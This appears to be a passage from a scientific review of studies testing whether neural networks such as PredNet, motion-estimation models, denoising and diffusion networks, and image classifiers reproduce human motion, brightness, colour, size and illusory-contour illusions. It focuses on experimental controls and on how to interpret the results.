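PredNet also predicted large displacements in a few ordinary pictures, including a photograph of a building and a painting with columns. People see no motion in either. The researchers cut out the fragments where PredNet predicted motion, repeated each one 24 times around a ring, and showed the rings to three observers, two of whom were authors of the paper. To measure the illusion, they physically rotated each ring and found the speed at which an observer was equally likely to call it clockwise or anticlockwise. They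 repeated this with a mirrored copy to cancel any general preference for one direction.

All three observers saw both rings turn and agreed on the direction of each. The apparent speeds ranged from 0.18 to 0.48 degrees per second for one ring and from 0.29 to 0.96 for the other. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that PredNet detects the small units that make up motion illusions but ignores their surroundings, which keep people from seeing motion in the original pictures. However, the experiment did not include control rings made from fragments in which PredNet had predicted no motion. Many asymmetric fragments might seem to turn when repeated 24 times around a ring, whether or not PredNet had predicted motion in them.

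Sinapayen and Watanabe used PredNet to design illusions. Their program generated rings of repeated patterns, scored each design by the motion PredNet predicted for it, then altered the best designs and repeated the process. They argue that if a network's errors also fool people, its resemblance to human vision is probably more than superficial. In their study, 293 people rated eight of the program's designs, including one control for which PredNet predicted no motion, as well as Rotating Snakes and a Fraser-Wilcox figure.

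The black-and-white designs with predicted rotation got a higher typical rating than the Fraser-Wilcox figure, though a much lower one than Rotating Snakes. The colour designs had a typical rating of zero, the same as the control, even though the program had given them high scores. About a third of participants did see some motion in them. PredNet also predicted the kind of motion poorly. In most of the designs it predicted would expand or shrink, the people who saw motion mainly reported rotation.

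The successes also depended on the scoring rules and layout that Sinapayen and Watanabe chose. With earlier rules, the program produced designs in which PredNet predicted motion but they and others they asked saw none. They then adjusted the rules by trial and error to favour features common in known illusions, such as many neighbouring points moving in similar directions. They also fixed the layout as concentric rings with patterns facing alternate ways, much like Rotating Snakes. Running the program with an untrained network in place of PredNet, and showing people those designs too, would reveal how much the trained network contributed.

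### Models that estimate motion directly

PredNet produces images, and researchers have to work out the motion from them. Other networks take two or more frames and directly estimate how far each point has moved. In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested ten such models on Rotating Snakes. Some were standard engineering models, such as RAFT, and others had designs partly based on the motion areas of the primate brain.

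The figures came in grey, blue-yellow and red-green versions, and most people see all of them turning anticlockwise. Each had a matching control with the segments reordered. The researchers also rotated the controls to check whether the models could detect real motion, and all but one did.

Eye movements and blinks trigger the illusion in people. Kirubeswaran and Storrs add that people can also see it when the picture flashes up briefly, or jumps while their eyes are still, so the trigger may be a sudden change in the image on the retina. Rosario and colleagues therefore varied the viewing conditions too. They showed the models identical frames, a picture appearing after a blank, and a picture that jumped by 15 to 120 pixels to imitate eye movements of different sizes.

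To score a model, they compared its estimates with the motion of a disk that really was turning anticlockwise. At each point *i*, the model gives an arrow **p***ᵢ* and the turning disk gives an arrow **r***ᵢ*:

score = Σ(**p***ᵢ* · **r***ᵢ*) / √(Σ|**p***ᵢ*|² × Σ|**r***ᵢ*|²)

A score of 1 means the model's arrows match the rotation, and −1 means they match the reverse rotation. If a model detects only the jump, all its arrows are parallel. They point with the rotation on one side of the disk and against it on the other, so the score is 0. The jump alone therefore cannot produce a score that indicates rotation, but it can lower the score of a model that does detect rotation. For example, a perfect rotation added to a uniform shift three times as large would score only 0.32.

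The standard models estimated little or no motion in identical frames. When the picture jumped, their estimates followed the jump and were almost identical for illusions and controls. Only one of the ten models, Dual, came close to the human pattern.

Dual has one channel for *first-order* motion, in which light and dark areas change position, and another for *higher-order* motion, such as a moving patch of texture with the same average brightness as its background. A later stage combines the local signals over several rounds. With small jumps, Dual estimated anticlockwise motion for the grey and blue-yellow snakes and scored near zero on their controls. Reversing the order of the segments reversed the estimated rotation. However, people see the whole disk turn smoothly, whereas Dual estimated rotation only in patches, whose position depended on the direction of the jump.

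Dual often estimated rotation in the wrong direction for the red-green snakes, but which version failed depended on the test. *Rotating Snakes Illusion Reveals Limitations of Visual-Motion Models* (Rosario, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and shorter paper, had found the wrong direction for the blue-yellow version. The 2026 paper also tested each version with 1,000 random combinations of jump size, direction and timing, and the grey version failed.

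| Test of Dual | Grey | Blue-yellow | Red-green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, small jump | human direction | opposite | mixed |
| 2026, chosen jumps | human direction | human direction | often opposite |
| 2026, random jumps | opposite, no different from control | human direction | human direction |

The random test shows why controls matter even for a model with some success. The controls for the two coloured versions scored significantly below zero, so zero was not a neutral baseline. It is better to measure how far each illusion scored above its own control. By that measure, Dual responded to the illusion in both coloured versions but not in the grey one. With 1,000 runs, though, even a slight average tendency is statistically significant.

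Rosario and colleagues also tested the models against Atala-Gérard and Bach's measurements, in which the choice of greys changes the strength and direction of the rotation people see. Dual again came closest, although some of its scores were negative.

### What Dual needs to produce the rotation

The researchers then tested which parts of Dual produced the effect. The first-order channel alone gave almost no rotation for the illusion. Adding the higher-order channel produced some, and later rounds of processing strengthened it, while rotation for the control stayed near zero throughout. Retraining Dual with either channel removed greatly weakened the effect. Removing both the training videos of untextured objects and those of objects with shiny or transparent surfaces also greatly weakened it. All the altered versions could still detect real rotation, so the changes had not simply broken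 the model. RAFT and a close relative of Dual without the higher-order channel remained much less human-like even when trained on the same videos as Dual.

Rosario and colleagues take this to suggest that explanations of Rotating Snakes based only on first-order motion may be incomplete. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, describe a much simpler model, which suggests that first-order motion may be enough. It consists of standard first-order motion detectors whose output levels off when the signal is strong. With no training and no adjustable settings, it predicts the illusion both when the picture appears and when the eyes move across it. It also predicts the reversed rotation that people see with certain greys. PredNet can't be tested for this reversal because it predicts no rotation for grey snakes.

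Bach and Atala-Gérard's model implies that some neighbouring pairs of segments should seem to move in opposite directions, contrary to what Conway's observers reported. Still, it shows that first-order detectors can be enough to produce the rotation. The first-order networks may therefore have failed because of how those particular networks process the signals. The PredNet results are also a reason for caution about the effects of removing parts of Dual. If networks of one design can differ so much by chance, only training from several random starts can separate the effect of a missing channel from ordinary variation.

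Other motion illusions gave different results. In the Ouchi figure, a central patch of small bars seems to slide against a surround of bars at right angles to those in the patch. Dual and its first-order relative estimated different motion for the centre and the surround, but RAFT did not. In a conference abstract on the same research, *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*, Cheng, Rosario and colleagues (2026) conclude that first-order mechanisms account well for this illusion. None of the models captured the central drift illusion, in which wedge-shaped sectors seem to rotate slowly even when a person looks straight at them.

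The evidence is stronger for the Ouchi figure than for Rotating Snakes, but the full paper gives reasons for caution. The two models separated the centre from the surround even when the frames were identical, whereas people see the sliding when their eyes move. The estimated direction of motion also did not always match what people see. A model might produce different estimates for the two regions just because their bars run in different directions. A control figure with the same two orientations but no apparent sliding would test this.

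### A control that matches what people see

A no-illusion control looks different from the illusion. Maechler and Soni (2025), in *Video DNNs do not see motion illusions*, also used controls that look the same as the illusion but differ physically. They studied the double-drift illusion, in which a small striped patch moves along a straight path while its stripes drift at right angles to that path. People who see the patch out of the corner of their eye report a slanted path between the two directions.

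Maechler and Soni compared this video with one in which the patch really follows the slanted path. If a network shared the illusion, its later layers should respond similarly to the two videos, as later stages of human vision do. In every network they tested, activity at all layers reflected the patch's physical path. Blurring the frames to imitate peripheral vision did not change this result. The networks' activity did resemble activity in several early visual areas of people who had watched closely matched videos.

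Such a control makes a negative result more informative because it shows what the network's activity would have looked like if the network had shared the illusion. The result also fits one explanation of double drift, that the brain combines uncertain signals about position and motion into a best guess. Blurring removes detail from the video, but the network still receives exact, repeatable pixel values, so it may not need the stripes' drift to estimate where the patch is.

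## Brightness and colour illusions in the output of image-restoring networks

PredNet outputs video, and researchers need a separate algorithm to find motion in it. Brightness and colour are easier to measure, because some networks return a still picture whose pixel values researchers can read directly. These networks learn to remove noise or blur from damaged copies of photographs, and training adjusts their connections to bring the output closer to the originals. Researchers then give the trained network an undamaged picture of an illusion with two physically identical targets and compare the targets in the output.

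Suppose two squares both have a brightness of 0.50, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with one on a white background and the other on a black one. People see the square on white as darker. If the network returns 0.45 for that square and 0.55 for the other, it has shifted them in the same direction as human perception. If it returns 0.47 for both, it has darkened both squares but shows no illusion.

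This illusion is an example of *contrast*, in which a target appears to shift away from its surround. The opposite is *assimilation*, in which it appears to shift towards the surround. For example, a greyish background can look blue or green under a grid of that colour, according to *A neural field model for color perception unifying assimilation and contrast* (2018).

Simple filters can produce both effects. A sharpening filter, which subtracts part of the surround's brightness, produces contrast, as in the earlier example of a grey patch. A smoothing filter that returns 0.8 times the target's brightness plus 0.2 times the surround's produces assimilation, because the square on white becomes 0.60 and the one on black 0.40. Removing noise generally requires smoothing, and removing blur requires sharpening, so small restoration networks will probably change the targets, though it is less obvious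 that they should change them as human vision does.

### The first results

Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) reported in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions* that image-restoring networks reproduce brightness and colour illusions in their output. The researchers trained one network to remove noise, one to remove blur and one to correct the colour cast that lighting gives a photograph. Each had a single hidden layer of eight filters, 5 pixels wide.

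They tested five figures in greyscale and colour: White's illusion, the Dungeon illusion (target squares among black or white ones), the Hong-Shevell illusion (a target ring among other rings), identical circles on a background that shades from dark to light, and the Chevreul illusion, in which uniform bands look lighter along one edge and darker along the other.

In greyscale, the denoising network matched the direction of the illusion humans see for every figure except Chevreul. The deblurring network reproduced the Chevreul illusion but reversed the Dungeon illusion. The colour-correcting network also reversed Dungeon and did not reproduce Chevreul. In colour, the denoising network did not match human perception for the gradient figure, and the deblurring network did not match it for Hong-Shevell.

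The size of the pattern also mattered. People usually see a stronger effect in a finer pattern. The denoising network's effect on the grey Dungeon figure did vanish when the researchers enlarged the targets from 4 pixels to 8, but it also weakened when they made the pattern finer. In a version of the network with filters 15 pixels wide, shrinking the targets from 4 pixels to 3 turned assimilation into contrast.

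Changes in design had similar effects. A denoising network with four hidden layers showed weak Dungeon and gradient illusions in greyscale. Adding layers that shrink the image reversed the Dungeon effect. Adding shortcuts that carry information past some layers removed both effects, except in one design at the finest scale. Engineers make such choices for reasons unrelated to illusions, so a result from one network is weak evidence about denoising networks in general.

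### Direction and size in a larger set of networks

In a follow-up paper, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) trained six networks with two or four hidden layers to remove noise, blur or both. They also tested a 17-layer denoiser that other researchers had built for practical use. The simpler networks shifted the targets in the direction humans perceive in about 80 per cent of cases, while the 17-layer network hardly changed them.

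The table gives the amount of green in the targets of four coloured figures, before and after two of the networks processed them.

| Coloured figure | Target with more green, as people see it | Both targets, input | Two-hidden-layer denoiser (left, right) | 17-layer denoiser (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon | right | 1.00 | 0.38, 0.76 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Hong-Shevell | left | 1.00 | 0.74, 0.53 | 0.99, 0.98 |
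| White's | left | 0.50 | 0.64, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.49 |
| Gradient | right | 0.50 | 0.63, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 |

The smaller network shifts three figures in the right direction and the gradient in the wrong one. Its changes are also very large. The green in the left Dungeon target falls from 1.00 to 0.38, although the picture needed no restoring. On noisy images, networks of this size failed to recover about 11 per cent of the clean picture, compared with 2 per cent for the 17-layer network. Part of the "illusion" may therefore be poor restoration of fine patterns.

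The deblurring results also differ between the two studies. The 2018 one-layer network showed the grey Dungeon illusion in the opposite direction to humans and the coloured gradient illusion in the same direction. For the 2019 two-layer network, both directions were reversed. The extra layer may explain the difference, but so may chance, since PredNets trained from different random starts also differed in the direction of their illusions.

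The published version, *Color illusions also deceive CNNs for low-level vision tasks* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2020), added a 21-layer deblurring network. In the two deepest networks, the effects were very small, and about 60 per cent of the greyscale effects were not in the direction that humans perceive. The abstract now states that some of the networks' illusions can be inconsistent with human perception.

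### Asymmetric colour matching

Comparing the targets in the output assumes that the output corresponds to what a person perceives. *Asymmetric colour matching*, a standard method in vision science, avoids this assumption. An observer looks at a test patch on a coloured surround and adjusts a second patch on a neutral background until the two look the same. The difference between the test colour and the chosen colour measures the size of the illusion. If a grey patch on red looks slightly green, the observer chooses a slightly green match.

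Researchers can run the same test on a network by recording its response to the test patch on the coloured surround, then searching for the colour that produces an equal response on the neutral background. They do not have to interpret the response, and the result is in the same units as the human result.

The smoothing filter described earlier can shift a match in the opposite direction from a person's. Let redness be 0 for neutral grey and 1 for the surround. A grey patch on that surround gives a response of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. On the neutral background, a patch must have a redness of 0.25 to give the same response, because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The filter therefore matches the grey patch to a reddish one, while a person would choose a greenish one.

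The 2019 study simulated Ware and Cowan's 1982 experiment with people, using nine test colours on red, green and blue surrounds. People's matches moved away from the surround, but those of all six smaller networks moved towards it. The shifts in the networks with four hidden layers were about as large as people's. The 17-layer network's shifts were tiny, though some went in the human direction. The simulated surrounds were slightly less saturated than the originals, but Gomez-Villa and colleagues judged this too small a difference to explain the reversal.

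The surround changes the networks' response to an identical target, and in that sense they are "deceived". On these simple displays, however, their error is the opposite of the one people make. A study that checked only whether the surround had an effect would have counted both errors as the same illusion.

### What a simple filter explains

To find out why the networks assimilate, the researchers approximated each one with a linear filter, in which every output value is a fixed weighted sum of the input pixels. The filter accounted for 94 to 95 per cent of the smaller networks' response to photographs, but only 40 per cent of the 17-layer network's.

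The filter had some human-like properties. It separated light from dark, pink from green and yellow-orange from blue, much as human colour vision does. It also smoothed colour more than brightness, and people are likewise less sensitive to fine detail in colour. Both properties follow from the statistics of photographs. The best linear filter for removing noise keeps this fraction of the picture at each level of detail:

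fraction kept = signal power / (signal power + noise power)

The filter keeps 90 per cent where the signal is nine times as strong as the noise, and 25 per cent where it is a third as strong. Fine variations of colour are weak in photographs, so the filter removes most of them along with the noise.

Smoothing also spreads the surround's colour into the target, which explains the assimilation. People have similar sensitivities but still see contrast on these displays, so human vision must do something the filter does not.

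This filter is a control for the claim that the networks share more with people than simple filtering. Agreement in about 80 per cent of cases does not establish that claim, because untrained filters can do as well. Kobayashi and Shapiro (2025), in *Relationships among lightness illusions uncovered by analyses of individual differences*, measured illusions in 219 people and compared the results with three fixed-filter models. The best model, FLODOG, predicted the right direction for 24 of 26 figures, but the sizes it predicted did not correlate significantly with the sizes people reported. On a second set of figures, measured in 118 people, it predicted the right direction for only 9 of 14.

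Counting figures has another weakness. In Kobayashi and Shapiro's data, people strongly affected by one assimilation illusion tended to be strongly affected by others, and the same was true of contrast illusions, but the two tendencies were largely independent. Several assimilation figures in a test set are therefore partly repeats of a single test, and a network that mainly smooths the image could pass most of them.

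Gomez-Villa and colleagues used other controls. The neutral background in their matching test removes the coloured inducer. They trained networks on different tasks and found that the illusions depend on the task, and networks trained on colour-calibrated photographs developed similar filters. But all of these networks learned from photographs. Testing untrained networks, or networks trained on artificial patterns, would show whether the effect requires natural images.

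The researchers regard the illusions as a by-product of learning to process natural images, an explanation similar to the Bayesian one for motion illusions. The linear analysis supports this for the small networks. The explanation is harder to reconcile with the 17-layer network, which restores photographs best and shows almost no illusion. The researchers reply that the illusion images contain no noise, so a good denoiser should leave them unchanged. That is reasonable, but it suggests that the effect also depends on the small networks' limited ability to tell a clean picture from a noisy one.

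### Other training tasks

Corney and Lotto (2007) varied the training images in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?* They trained networks on artificial scenes to estimate *reflectance*, the proportion of light that a surface reflects. The networks showed brightness contrast, but White's illusion appeared only when the scenes were three-dimensional. *A Unified Account of Lightness Illusions via Edge-Based Reconstruction of Natural Images* (Saha, Konkle and Alvarez, 2026) proposes another task, rebuilding a photograph from its edges. A network doing this has to infer a surface's lightness from its borders, so the surroundings directly influence the target.

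Patel, Flachot and colleagues (2025), in *A deep convolutional neural network trained for lightness constancy*, compared a reflectance network with people on the same images, including control figures. The network predicted the direction of most of the illusions, including simultaneous contrast, and followed people's matches more closely than three classic models did. It failed on White's illusion and a checkerboard illusion. In Kobayashi and Shapiro's data, checkerboard figures belong with assimilation, and White's illusion is partly distinct from both the contrast and assimilation groups. This network therefore seems to handle contrast better than assimilation, whereas the small restoration networks assimilated even where people see contrast. Neither kind of network switches between contrast and assimilation as human vision does.

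Even where such a network agrees with people, it may rely on different information. Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, gave people and a similar network a matching task in computer-generated scenes. One grey patch lay in the shade of a large sphere. The observer adjusted a second patch, usually under brighter light, until its surface seemed to be the same shade of grey. The researchers scored each match with the *Thouless ratio*:

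ratio = log(chosen reflectance / equal-light reflectance) / log(true reflectance / equal-light reflectance)

The equal-light reflectance is the setting at which both patches send the same amount of light to the eye. Suppose the shaded patch reflects 40 per cent of the light that falls on it, and the other patch receives twice as much light. Someone who matches only the light reaching the eye chooses 20 per cent and scores 0, while someone who judges the surface perfectly chooses 40 per cent and scores 1. The seven people in the analysis averaged 0.32, equivalent to choosing 25 per cent in this example, and the network averaged 0.79, equivalent to about 35 per cent.

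The researchers then removed cues one at a time. When they made the contrast between each patch and its immediate surround uninformative, people's average fell to 0.09, but the network's did not change significantly. When they removed the shadows on the floor, the network did much worse, while people did about as well as before. Three training runs gave similar results, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance in training.

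A further control removed every intended cue to the lighting. People scored 0.04, as expected. A version of the network trained on images from a different rendering program averaged 0.07, reliably above zero. That program leaves more grain in shaded areas, and the network had learned to use this artefact. This version scored 0.97 with the cues intact, so without the control, its use of the grain could have been mistaken for an excellent grasp of light and shade.

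### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting with random noise and removing it over many steps. One variant, DDIM, has no randomness in its steps, so researchers can also run it backwards and turn a picture into noise. In *The Art of Deception* (2024), Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues ran illusions backwards for a few steps and measured the targets in the partly transformed picture. At step *t*, this is:

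**z***ₜ* = √*a* × **z**₀ + √(1 − *a*) × **ε**

Here **z**₀ is the original, *a* is a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the steps proceed, and **ε** is the noise that the network predicts. At least in a model that works directly on pixels, two identical targets contribute equally to the first term, so any difference between them must come from the predicted noise, which depends on their surroundings. When the targets were grey squares on white and black, the square on white became darker than the one on black, as it also looks to people. The supplement to *The Art of Deception* reports the same effect in a model that works on pixels, so the effect does not depend on the image compressor in Stable Diffusion, the main model tested.

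Gomez-Villa and colleagues then ran the model on 22,366 greyscale illusions, each with a marked region that should look darker than it is. They counted a success if the region darkened past a threshold. The table gives the percentage of successes.

| Method | Lenient threshold | Middle threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, 10 steps | 100.0 | 98.9 | 84.2 |
| Diffusion model, 5 steps | 99.9 | 91.4 | 44.0 |
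| ODOG, a model made of fixed filters | 72.4 | 57.1 | 36.6 |
| Earlier denoising network | 71.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Image compressor alone | 73.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The compressor is a useful control because it only encodes and decodes the picture. It passes the lenient threshold as often as the denoising network does, so a score of just over 70 per cent at that threshold is weak evidence that a model reproduces the illusions. The diffusion model scored higher than the other methods at all three thresholds, though with 5 steps its lead over ODOG at the strict threshold was small.

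A more serious weakness of the test is that the correct change is always darkening. A process that darkened every picture enough would score 100 per cent, just as a model that always answers "top" can appear to see the Müller-Lyer illusion. Measuring an identical target that should look lighter would expose such a process. With 10 steps, the diffusion model also scored between 90 and 100 per cent on three smaller sets of colour illusions, where the expected change depended on the question. The compressor scored at most 21 per cent on these sets. Uniform darkening is less likely to explain those results.

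The researchers also used a diffusion model to create illusions. They placed targets of the same colour in a picture as the model generated it, and adjusted the rest of the picture to increase the difference between the targets' intermediate values. Fifteen people then judged whether the targets in each picture were identical. They answered "different" for 64 per cent of these pictures, compared with 13 per cent of control pictures made without the adjustment, so the procedure produces illusions.

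It is less clear that the diffusion model's resemblance to human vision is responsible. ODOG, which is not trained, also detected many more illusions in the adjusted pictures, 61 per cent compared with 0.3 per cent at the strict threshold. People reported only whether the targets differed, so the experiment could not show whether the colours had shifted in the direction the model predicted, and direction is what the earlier networks got wrong.

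Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, compared networks with people in more detail, but on the naturalness of pictures rather than their brightness. He added noise to pictures and measured the error of 25 image and video generators in predicting that noise, while people rated how natural the same pictures looked. The error for a single picture was a poor guide to naturalness, since removing a shadow could lower it while making the scene less natural. Fukiage therefore compared each picture with a control in which he had mirrored part of the scene, so that the objects stayed the same but the shadows, reflections or direction of light no longer fitted. For these pairs, the change in the best generator's error had a correlation of 0.64 with the change in people's ratings. This agreement did not hold for the colour of reflections, where people noticed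 small mismatches of hue but the generators' response weakened.

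## Illusions measured in a network's internal activity

Restoration networks and diffusion models return pictures, but many vision networks return only a label such as "cheetah", which has no brightness or length to measure. For these networks, researchers can examine internal activity instead. Each layer contains many units, and each unit computes one number from part of the picture. Units that apply the same filter at different positions form a *channel*. In the usual test, researchers show the network two physically equal targets, record the activity at each target's position, and check whether the two recordings differ in the way people perceive the targets to differ.

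A difference in internal activity is, alone, weak evidence that a network sees an illusion. Units in deep layers take input from an area much larger than the target, so their activity also reflects the surroundings. Almost any network will therefore show different activity for two equal grey squares on different backgrounds.

The result can also depend on which activity the researchers analyse. Jang and Sinha (2025, *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?*) studied the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and two other size illusions. In this preliminary work, units at the target responded to its physical size, regardless of the inducers. But size estimates based on the whole pattern of activity in a layer showed human-like errors in the deeper layers.

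With enough comparisons, a positive result will appear by chance. Testing a network with 41 blocks of units at six levels of added noise gives 246 comparisons. Even if none of them reflected an illusion, about 12 would pass the usual 5 per cent test of significance. Researchers who also try several measures have even more chances of a false positive.

### The scintillating grid

The scintillating grid has white disks where grey bars cross on a black background. Black smudges seem to flicker inside the disks. In *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid*, Sun and Dekel (2021) looked for an equivalent of this illusion in VGG-19 and ResNet-101, two networks trained to classify photographs. They darkened the disks from white to black in small steps and measured how much the activity in a late layer differed from its activity for the original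 picture.

Normally this distance should grow with every step. But if the network represents the white disks as partly black, the picture with black disks should be closer to the original than a picture with grey disks. In VGG-19, the distance rose until the disks reached a luminance of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then fell.

Contrast offers a simpler explanation. The bars had a luminance of 0.5, so disks of a similar grey almost merge with them, which could make that picture the least like the original even without an illusion. Two of the controls, which removed the bars or moved them away from the disks, cannot rule this out. In both, the background behind the disks is black, so black disks merge with it and should produce the greatest distance. The distance did rise steadily, as expected under either explanation.

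Wavy bars make a better control, because they weaken the illusion for people but still cross at the disks. With wavy bars, the distance fell less after its peak. Sun and Dekel also drew a thin, lighter ring around each disk to keep it visible, and tested disks on plain grey. They concluded that loss of contrast may explain some of the effect, but not all of it. Sun and Dekel were the only people who rated how strong the illusion looked.

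An earlier version of the study, *ImageNet-trained deep neural network exhibits illusion-like response to the Scintillating Grid* (2019), used the picture with black disks as the reference and a different measure of the fall in distance. VGG-19 also showed the effect in that version, but ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-101, showed little or none. ResNet-101 showed a clear effect in the 2021 analysis. Either the change of network or the change of analysis could explain the difference between the two ResNet results.

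### The Müller-Lyer figure in classification networks

Ward (2019), in *Exploring Perceptual Illusions in Deep Neural Networks*, gave people and VGG-19 the same matching task. Each trial had a Müller-Lyer figure and two lines to compare with it. Ward counted as the network's choice the line whose activity in a late layer was more similar to the figure's. People judged the line with arrowheads to be 16 per cent shorter than it was and the line with tails 22 per cent longer. The network underestimated both, by 37 per cent and 5 per cent respectively, so it reproduced the difference between the two versions but not people's overestimate of the line with tails. It showed no Ponzo illusion, and in the Ebbinghaus figure it overestimated both targets by about half.

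Ward recognised that the network might be comparing whole figures instead of the targets. Because the fins enlarge a Müller-Lyer figure, a network doing this should have overestimated the lines, but it underestimated them in both versions. This argument does not explain the difference between the two versions. The figure with tails is wider, so a network that responded to overall width would also treat it as longer.

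Zhang, Yoshida and Li (2023), in *Decoding Illusion Perception*, compared networks on the Müller-Lyer figure. Zhang (2024), in *Optical Illusions in Assessing Deep Neural Networks and Human Vision*, describes tests on eight networks. Twelve volunteers first adjusted lines with fins until they looked as long as plain lines. Their settings were used to make pairs of lines, one with arrowheads and one with tails, that looked equal but differed in length. The lines in the control pairs were equal in length but looked different. In VGG-19, ResNet-101 and AlexNet, the pairs that looked equal produced the most similar activity. Four of the other networks showed no clear pattern.

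Overall width could explain this result too. The line with tails has to be shorter than the line with arrowheads for the two to look equal, and shortening it also makes the widths of the two figures more alike.

*Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion* included a control for this problem. It trained a simple classifier to judge line length, either from the raw pixels or from the layers of HMAX, a model of the brain's object-recognition pathway. The classifier's bias was largest with the raw pixels. A system can therefore make the Müller-Lyer error without any human-like processing, so studies of deeper networks need to show an effect beyond what the pixels alone would produce.

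### Illusory contours

The Kanizsa square consists of four disks, each with a quarter cut out. When the cut-outs face inwards, people see a square with edges running across the blank space between the disks, and its interior looks slightly brighter than the background. According to *Abutting Grating Illusion* (2022), about a third of the neurons in V2, an early visual area of the brain, respond to illusory contours.

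In a 2018 experiment described in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (Pang, O'May and colleagues, 2021), Baker and colleagues trained the network AlexNet to distinguish fat shapes from thin ones. They then compared the parts of the picture that influenced its answers with the parts that influence people. People use the blank space between the inducers (the figures that produce the illusory contours), but the network relied on the inducers' orientation.

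*Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) argues that this does not prove the absence of illusory contours, which might still exist in the network's internal activity. In the study, aligned fragments of a shape produced activity more like that of the complete shape than disordered fragments did. But Pang and colleagues point out that aligned fragments also share correctly placed corners with the complete shape, so the similarity could come from the corners rather than from an illusory contour.

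Pang and colleagues built a network with feedback, in which higher layers predict the activity of lower ones. They trained it to distinguish real squares from four inducers in random orientations. They then tested it on inducers that all faced inwards, which form the illusory square, and on a no-illusion control in which they all faced outwards. Neither arrangement had appeared in training. The network gave the answer "square" an average probability of 48 per cent for the inward inducers and 20 per cent for the outward ones. Comparable networks without feedback gave less than 1 per cent for both.

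Corners could explain these answers too, so Pang and colleagues examined the picture that the network reconstructs from its own activity. For dark inducers, the blank area just inside the illusory edges was about 0.02 brighter than the area just outside, on a scale from 0 to 1. A real square gives a difference of 0.3 to 0.6. The illusory difference was 5 to 10 times smaller with outward inducers, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the feedback.

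Blurring might produce the same pattern. Near the middle of each illusory edge, dark inducers that face inwards have more black just outside the square than just inside it, so blurring them would darken the outside. Inducers that face outwards have equal amounts of black on both sides. Applying a smoothing filter to the same images would show how much of the effect occurs without a network.

In *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks*, Kobayashi and Nishida (2026) looked for the illusory shape in convolutional networks trained to recognise objects. They recorded the activity that the inducers produced, then kept the inducers fixed and adjusted the rest of an image until it produced matching activity. An illusory shape appeared in images made from the early layers of several networks. None appeared with untrained networks or control images, so neither the design of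 the networks nor the method was enough to create one.

This result casts doubt on the idea that illusory contours require feedback. However, the original picture, which has no shape between the inducers, would also match the recorded activity. The experiment may therefore show only that early layers respond similarly whether or not the shape is there.

Tests with another figure, the *abutting grating*, have mostly been negative. In this figure, two sets of parallel lines meet out of step, and people see an edge between them. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Fan and colleagues tested 109 networks on handwritten digits drawn only with such edges, and most did little better than guessing. These failures are evidence that the networks miss the illusory edges only if the same networks can read digits with real outlines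 among similar lines. Zhang, Yang and colleagues did much better with a network that has feedback and an added edge-detection task, which shows that sensitivity to these edges can be built in.

### Denoising networks and their controls

Ranka and Chopra applied a wider range of controls. They tested nine models, six trained to remove noise and three to classify photographs, on 35 colour illusions. Each illusion had two targets of the same colour and a matching no-illusion control, with the targets on a plain white background.

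Most of the analysis concerns a diffusion model trained on photographs of churches. The researchers added a little noise to each picture, passed it through the network once and recorded the activity in a box around each target. For each layer they calculated an effect size:

*d* = average difference between the targets / standard deviation of that difference across pictures

If the average difference is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, *d* is 0.5, which the study counts as a medium effect. *d* reached 0.66 in the network's *bottleneck*, the middle layers where it represents the picture most coarsely, when the researchers took the most active channel at each position. Three other ways of combining the channels gave values between 0.36 and 0.39. The researchers mainly used the size of *d* without its sign, so a large value does not show that the activity differed in the direction people see.

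The illusions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much difference in activity as matched pictures with the context removed, which showed the targets on white. The targets' own colour and position therefore do not explain most of the difference. The evidence is imprecise, however, because the 95 per cent interval for this comparison in the bottleneck ran from −0.004 to 0.727, which just includes zero. Removing the context also removes the direct effect of the backgrounds on the units, so a more specific control would keep two different backgrounds but choose them so that the targets look equal.

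**Shuffled pixels.** Ranka and Chopra randomly rearranged the pixels inside one of the two boxes, which keeps the colours but destroys their arrangement. In the bottleneck, *d* fell from 0.66 to 0.21, so the mix of colours alone does not explain the effect. Shuffling a target of one uniform colour would change nothing, so the boxes must also have contained texture or background. Ranka and Chopra acknowledge that the boxes included some of the surrounding pixels that cause the illusions. The two measured areas therefore differed physically, even though the targets were identical.

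To test whether the boxes alone create a difference, the researchers used the same boxes on images of random pixels. By one measure, *d* in the bottleneck was 0.38 for the illusions and −0.72 for the random images, so the boxes alone do not produce the positive difference. But the study usually ignored the sign of *d*, and without the sign, the random images had the larger effect.

**Untrained networks.** An untrained network tests whether the design alone produces the effect. One measure was based on attention, the weights that control how information passes between positions. In one layer, it was +0.95 for the trained church network and negative for three untrained ones, which suggests that training mattered there. In the bottleneck, however, one of the untrained networks also passed the threshold of 0.5. For DiT, a diffusion model with a different design, the trained network scored 0.71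 and five untrained ones scored from 0.10 to 0.74, so the design may be enough to produce the effect.

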